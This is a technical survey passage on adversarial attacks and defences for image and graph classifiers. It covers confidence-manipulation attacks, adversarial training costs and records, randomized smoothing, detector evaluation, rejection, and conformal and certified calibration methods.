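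Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet and a vision transformer on small pictures in 100 classes, photographs of objects, and German traffic signs. They built black-box attacks from Square Attack and white-box attacks from PGD. The underconfidence, random and maximum miscalibration attacks all raised ECE to very high values, which is consistent with the table. Language models that state their confidence in words are also vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, although many of the answers also changed.

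Ledda and colleagues point out that every attack of this kind depends on the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach for each input within the budget. They argue that training on adversarial examples brings these limits closer together and so protects confidence as well as labels. Galil and El-Yaniv had found no significant benefit when they ran ACE on an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0, but their results suggest that the training helped against very small changes. With a white-box budget of 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 14.5% for the adversarially trained network and 29.2% for the ordinary one. With ten times the budget, the rates were 57.0% and 55.3%, so the benefit seems to have disappeared. Narrower limits would not guarantee calibration, since a model's confidence can be both stable and wrong.

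### Attacks on graph networks

Some classifiers label the points, or nodes, of a network instead of images. A bank might treat accounts as nodes and transactions as links between them, and train a graph neural network to label each account as fraudulent or legitimate. Each label depends partly on the node's neighbours, so an attacker can influence the result by adding or removing links.

In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to these models. They let the attacker change only links attached to the target node, as a fraudster might do by making extra transactions. A link either exists or doesn't, so if changing one flips the label, the attacker can't make a smaller change instead. The original underconfidence attack makes a flip more likely because it brings the top two classes level, and the next change can then easily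 put the wrong one ahead. It can also stop too early when there are many classes, because the top two may tie at almost 50% each when confidence could still go lower.

Dang and colleagues instead push all the class probabilities towards equal values. Their attack gives less weight to links that seem likely to flip the label, keeps several candidate sets of changes at once, and tries to restore the original label if it does flip. In a test on 100 nodes, the original approach worked on 76 and lowered confidence by an average of 29 percentage points. The new attack worked on all 100 and lowered it by 36. Changing links at random also worked on all 100 and lowered confidence by 24 points, so about two thirds of the effect needed no optimisation. Random changes to images do far less damage than optimised ones.

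The table gives ECE for models the researchers had first calibrated with temperature scaling. In all four collections, the nodes are research papers and the links are citations. The figures without an attack come from the overconfidence test.

| Collection | Unattacked | Overconfidence | Underconfidence, original | Underconfidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
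| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| CiteSeer | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

The new underconfidence attack gave the highest ECE in every row. The overconfidence attack was weaker, and it lowered the ECE on CiteSeer. Across five calibration methods and these four collections, the ECE fell or stayed the same under the overconfidence attack in 7 of the 20 combinations, although Dang and colleagues describe the attack as consistently effective. This is probably because some of the models were already underconfident, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy.

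## Defences: training, guarantees and rejecting inputs

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, has held up better against adaptive attacks than most other defences. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found two defences free of gradient masking, and both used adversarial training.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image an attacker could make within the budget:

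$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+r), y)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximum is the same fixed-budget problem that PGD tries to solve, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve either exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack them with a few steps of PGD, keeping the weights fixed.
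2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, keeping the perturbations fixed.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch, using the updated network.

The attack has to start again each time the weights change, because a perturbation that fooled the old network may not fool the new one.

A linear classifier with two classes shows what this does to the weights, because its inner problem has an exact solution. If the correct class leads by $g$, the worst L-infinity perturbation reduces the lead by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training minimises

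$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\left(g - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|\right)}\right)$$

In the earlier example, the photograph had a lead of 2, and a change of one grey level per value could reduce that lead by 5.9. The loss on that photograph is 0.127 in ordinary training but about 3.9 in adversarial training. Adversarial training can lower this larger loss by shrinking any weight that helps the attacker more than it helps the correct class.

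### The cost in computing and clean accuracy

Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With the ten steps common on CIFAR-10, a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Training with a single gradient step takes much less computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) started from a fast training method that failed this way in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.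 A multi-step method still did better but took several times as much computation. However, a basic ten-step version that Gonçalves and colleagues trained on the same architecture reached only 44.28%, so the rest of the training recipe can matter more than the number of steps.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table gives averages for each group, the average loss of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and the leaderboard's best result in July 2026. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

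| Images and budget | Networks | Clean, average | Robust, average | Clean accuracy lost | Best robust accuracy (and clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 75.28% (93.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 87.28% (95.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 44.78% (75.1%) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 62.12% (78.8%) |

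About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a clean accuracy figure for the exact one. The ImageNet comparisons all use the exact architecture, but Bunzel took many of the ordinary networks' figures from older training recipes. Newer recipes produce better ordinary networks, so the loss on ImageNet may be larger than 8.5 points.

We should expect some loss of clean accuracy if ordinary networks rely on useful features that an attacker can reverse. But networks can also lose clean accuracy without becoming more robust. A popular variant of adversarial training called TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, when Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2 to 6, clean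 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%.

### The best results so far

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) hold the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 record with *MeanSparse*. They took an adversarially trained network, froze its weights, and measured the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel on the training set. They then added a step before every activation function that replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. The added step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to the record 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

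Some of that gain might come from gradient masking. Amini and colleagues note that the added step has zero gradient wherever it replaces a value, which is why they add it only after training. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, but an attack that ignored the added step when computing gradients would be a better test. Wu and colleagues came close to the CIFAR-10 record without any such step, using a large vision transformer that reached 74.97% under the same attack and budget, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

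Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported a higher ImageNet result than the leaderboard's record, with 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 83.9% clean accuracy. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images and tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, as the leaderboard does.

All of these networks date from 2025 or earlier. Bunzel found nothing newer than 2024 on the leaderboard, so the records may understate what current methods and computers could achieve. The records are still low for security purposes, because an attacker who can choose which picture to alter would succeed on about one in four pictures against the best CIFAR-10 network.

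### Whether scale closes the gap

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. But Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power helped adversarial training less than it helped ordinary training.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to plan a larger network that reached 74%. The curves level off near 90%, which would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, but it suggests that better methods will matter more than larger computers.

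They also found, in a small study, that people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original class. These images came from attacks on a robust network, which tend to change what a person sees. A budget of 8/255 is therefore slightly too large for its purpose, and a robust accuracy of 90% may be about the best achievable on this test.

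Much of the progress has come from training on artificial images. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a vision transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, accuracy was 73.8%.

Results on ImageNet are more encouraging. The table shows some of the networks that Wang and colleagues trained and their robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

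| Network and largest training set | Relative computing cost | Clean | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 points |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 points |
| ViT-L, LAION (400 million) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3 points |
| ViT-H, DataComp (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1 points |

Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off. Still, using 77 times the computing power reduced the difference between clean and robust accuracy by only about a quarter. Their perturbation budget was also half the size of the one on CIFAR-10, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Encouragingly, their largest network kept 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, although it was trained only on L-infinity attacks.

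Scaling up ordinary training doesn't have the same effect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks on pictures with coloured masks, pasted objects, blur and other visible changes. Attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 for every tenfold increase in parameters. But none of the image changes used the network's gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all networks without adversarial robustness fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

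Zimmerli and colleagues also trained networks on masked pictures. The networks then coped with masks of other shapes but not other colours. Adversarial training seems to protect mainly against changes that resemble those in training.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee that a better attack won't succeed. Randomized smoothing does, by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

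1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of each copy.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, usually one trained on noisy images.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

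$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, and at least 90% of all possible noisy copies of the cat photograph get the label "cat". No other class can have more than 10%, so

$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\left(1.28 + 1.28\right) = 0.32$$

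The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance $d$, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise towards the boundary exceeds $d$. The share of copies that stay on the correct side is therefore $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. If that share is 90%, $d$ is $1.28\sigma$, the radius above. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier with the same share of votes is easier to attack. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or weights, so it works for networks of any size.

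Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the owner estimates $p_A$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if the model classifies all 1,000 sampled copies as "cat", the owner can be 99.9% sure only that $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it classifies 100,000 copies, all as "cat", the radius rises to 0.95, an increase of only about half for a hundred times as much work.

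More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but also makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of photographs correctly with a guaranteed L2 radius of 0.5. The network of Wang and colleagues scored much higher against a budget four times as large, but it was tested only against the attacks in AutoAttack.

The guarantee covers L2 perturbations up to the radius and little else. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.32 covers a change of 1.5 grey levels to every value, well below the usual 8. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers only 0.2 grey levels. A sticker, a rotation or a change of lighting would normally exceed the radius.

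The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so an attacker may still be able to fool the underlying network on a single copy. The guarantee doesn't show that the winning class is correct, since a photograph of a cat that gets a steady majority for "dog" also has a radius. The owner estimates the vote from a sample, so there is a small chance (0.1% in the example) that the stated radius is too large.

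### Refusing suspicious inputs

An owner could also leave the classifier as it is and refuse any input that looks suspicious. The simplest rule is to refuse inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. An attacker who knows the threshold can exceed it by raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. With two classes, a 95% threshold requires a logit lead of only about 2.9. Some attacks get past such a rule even though they weren't designed to. In tests by Lu and colleagues, CLIP was often more confident about attacked images than about the originals, so the rule would have refused more of the originals.

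Another option is a detector, a separate test that looks for signs of tampering. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions the criticism that images altered by AutoAttack are easy to detect. But AutoAttack isn't designed to hide its changes, so detecting them is little evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who does hide them.

Carlini and Wagner tested that case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They attacked ten published detectors and got past all of them. When the detector was a second neural network, they combined it with the classifier into one network that had an extra class, "adversarial". If $D$ is the detector's score, positive for suspicious images, the extra class has the logit

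$$z_{\text{adv}} = (D + 1) \times \max_i z_i$$

As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the input. The altered photograph has logits of 0.5 (cat), 2.5 (dog) and 0 (fox). If $D$ is 0.4, the extra class has a logit of 3.5 and the combined network outputs "adversarial". If the attacker lowers $D$ to −0.2, the extra logit is 2.0 and the output is "dog". An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network therefore defeats the classifier and the detector together.

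Some detectors seemed to work only because of the images they were tested on. One examined directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. On MNIST, it mostly detected changes to the border pixels, which are black in almost every digit, and it didn't work on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr later gave a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose a classifier and detector together are robust at distance $\epsilon$. That is, they accept a clean image and label it correctly, and they either refuse or correctly label any altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

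1. Take an altered image that is within $\epsilon/2$ of some clean image.
2. Search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for any image that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the clean image is in that region.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. It is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the clean image, so its label must be correct.

The search in the second step would take far too long to run, so this isn't a practical defence, but it is useful for checking other people's results. Tramèr looked at 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. It is more likely that those detectors were poorly tested than that they achieved such a breakthrough. But the argument doesn't rule out good detectors. A fast detector might exist even if the matching classifier were too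 slow to use, and the detector handles a perturbation budget twice as large as the classifier's.

### Training for low confidence

Adversarial training normally teaches a network to give the correct answer on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, taught it to be unsure instead, so that a confidence threshold could refuse those images. For a perturbation $r$ and $K$ classes, the network learns to give the correct class the probability

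$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|r\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

and to divide the rest equally among the other classes. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. The table shows the resulting targets for ten classes with $\rho = 10$.

| Perturbation, as a share of the budget | Target probability of the correct class |
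|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 41.4% |
| 25% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% or more | 10% |

A network trained to give low confidence at the edge of the perturbation budget may continue to do so beyond it, whereas ordinary adversarial training doesn't constrain the network's predictions there. Stutz and colleagues trained only on L-infinity attacks and set the confidence threshold to reject about 1% of correctly classified clean images. With rejection, their networks were more robust than adversarially trained ones to larger L-infinity perturbations and to L2, L1 and L0 attacks, and had better clean accuracy. The researchers had to design their own attacks to maximise confidence, because an attack that stops at any wrong label would mostly produce images that the network rejects.

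The method counts a refusal as a success, which can be a problem. Based on the table, with a budget of 8 grey levels, a well-chosen change of less than one grey level should reduce the network's confidence to about 41%. An attacker could therefore make a service refuse legitimate pictures with changes that an ordinary adversarially trained network would probably ignore.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They proposed that refusing a slightly altered image should count as a partial error, and refusing a heavily altered one should count for less. They then used adaptive attacks to compare several methods that can refuse inputs, including the one by Stutz and colleagues. Their own method refuses an input if a further small perturbation changes its label, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared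 with existing methods. This result depends partly on how heavily refusals are penalised. The frequent refusals of the method by Stutz and colleagues would matter less in a system where a person can easily review refused inputs.

### Returning a set of classes

A classifier that is unsure could also return several classes instead of refusing to answer. Conformal prediction does this, with a guarantee that the set contains the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The common version, split conformal prediction, uses a set of labelled images that the network has not trained on:

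1. For each of these calibration images, compute the score $S = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and find a value $Q$ that slightly more than 90% of them don't exceed. With 99 images, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least $1 - Q$.

If $Q$ is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. The cat photograph has probabilities of 66.5% for "cat", 24.5% for "dog" and 9.0% for "fox", so its set contains "cat" and "dog".

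The guarantee assumes that calibration images and new images are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. An attacker who alters only the new images breaks this assumption. On the altered photograph, the probabilities were 11.1%, 82.1% and 6.7%, so the set would contain only "dog".

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens if the owner also attacks the calibration images. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class on those images, so $Q$ rises and the sets grow. If $Q$ rose to 0.9, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the set for the altered photograph would include "cat" again. When the calibration attack matches the real one, the calibration and test images are exchangeable, so the guarantee holds again.

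The owner usually doesn't know how strong the real attack will be. Qian and Xing therefore ask for which attack strengths the coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct class, stays within a tolerance $\beta$ of the target. With a target of 90% and a tolerance of 3 percentage points, it has to stay between 87% and 93%. The range of attack strengths that meets this condition has a width of about

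$$\frac{\beta}{\|\nabla f\| \times g}$$

where $\|\nabla f\|$ is how steeply the correct class's probability changes with the pixels, and $g$ is how densely those probabilities cluster around the threshold. A stronger calibration attack moves the range towards stronger attacks but doesn't widen it. Coverage can therefore be too high as well as too low. If nobody attacks, the sets are larger than they need to be. Qian and Xing also found that adversarial training made the sets smaller.

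Their claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the specific attack or norm seems too strong. Their proofs assume small L2 perturbations, and their experiments use the one-step L-infinity attack for both calibration and testing. If an attacker used PGD on a system calibrated with the one-step attack, the correct class's probabilities would probably be lower than the calibration scores suggest, and coverage would fall. The method suits an owner who can predict the attack reasonably well.

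Gendler and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that covers every L2 perturbation up to a chosen size, whatever attack produced it. It averages each class's score over many noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing. A perturbation of L2 norm $\delta$ can then change $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average score by at most $\delta/\sigma$, so the method raises $\Phi^{-1}$ of the threshold $Q$ by that amount. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.125$, the increase is 0.5, which raises a $Q$ of 0.8 to 0.91. The prediction set then includes every class with an average probability of at least 9%, instead of 20%. Yan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the original guarantee ignored the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. They corrected this and found ways to make the sets smaller.

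Both methods guarantee coverage only on average over images, so a 90% guarantee could still hold even if nearly all the misses were pictures of stop signs.

### Guaranteed limits on calibration error

Even when smoothing guarantees that a label can't change, an attacker can still change the model's confidence. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much damage this could do to calibration. They build on the fact that smoothing also limits confidence. If a class's average probability over noisy copies is $p$, then after any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $R$ it lies between

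$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.125$, a confidence of 90% can fall to 78.3% or rise to 96.3%, but no further.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 90 of them are right, so that its ECE is zero. The worst attack would lower confidence in the 90 correct answers to 78.3% and raise it in the 10 wrong ones to 96.3%. If these fall in different groups, the ECE becomes

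$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.783) + 0.1 \times 0.963 = 0.29$$

The same attack without a limit on confidence could push the ECE close to 1 when there are many classes, so the guarantee rules out the worst cases but still allows a lot of miscalibration.

The worst ECE is hard to compute for real predictions, which have many different confidence levels. Changing one prediction's confidence can move it into another group, where its error may cancel out another prediction's. Emde and colleagues approximate the worst case by treating the choice of group for each prediction as an optimisation problem. They give an exact formula for the worst value of a related measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong). Each prediction adds to this score separately, so the score is worst when every correct prediction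 has the lowest allowed confidence and every wrong one has the highest.

These limits hold for the smoothed model on a particular set of labelled images, provided the L2 perturbation to each image is no larger than $R$. Emde and colleagues also trained models on attacks designed to damage calibration, which improved calibration under attack.
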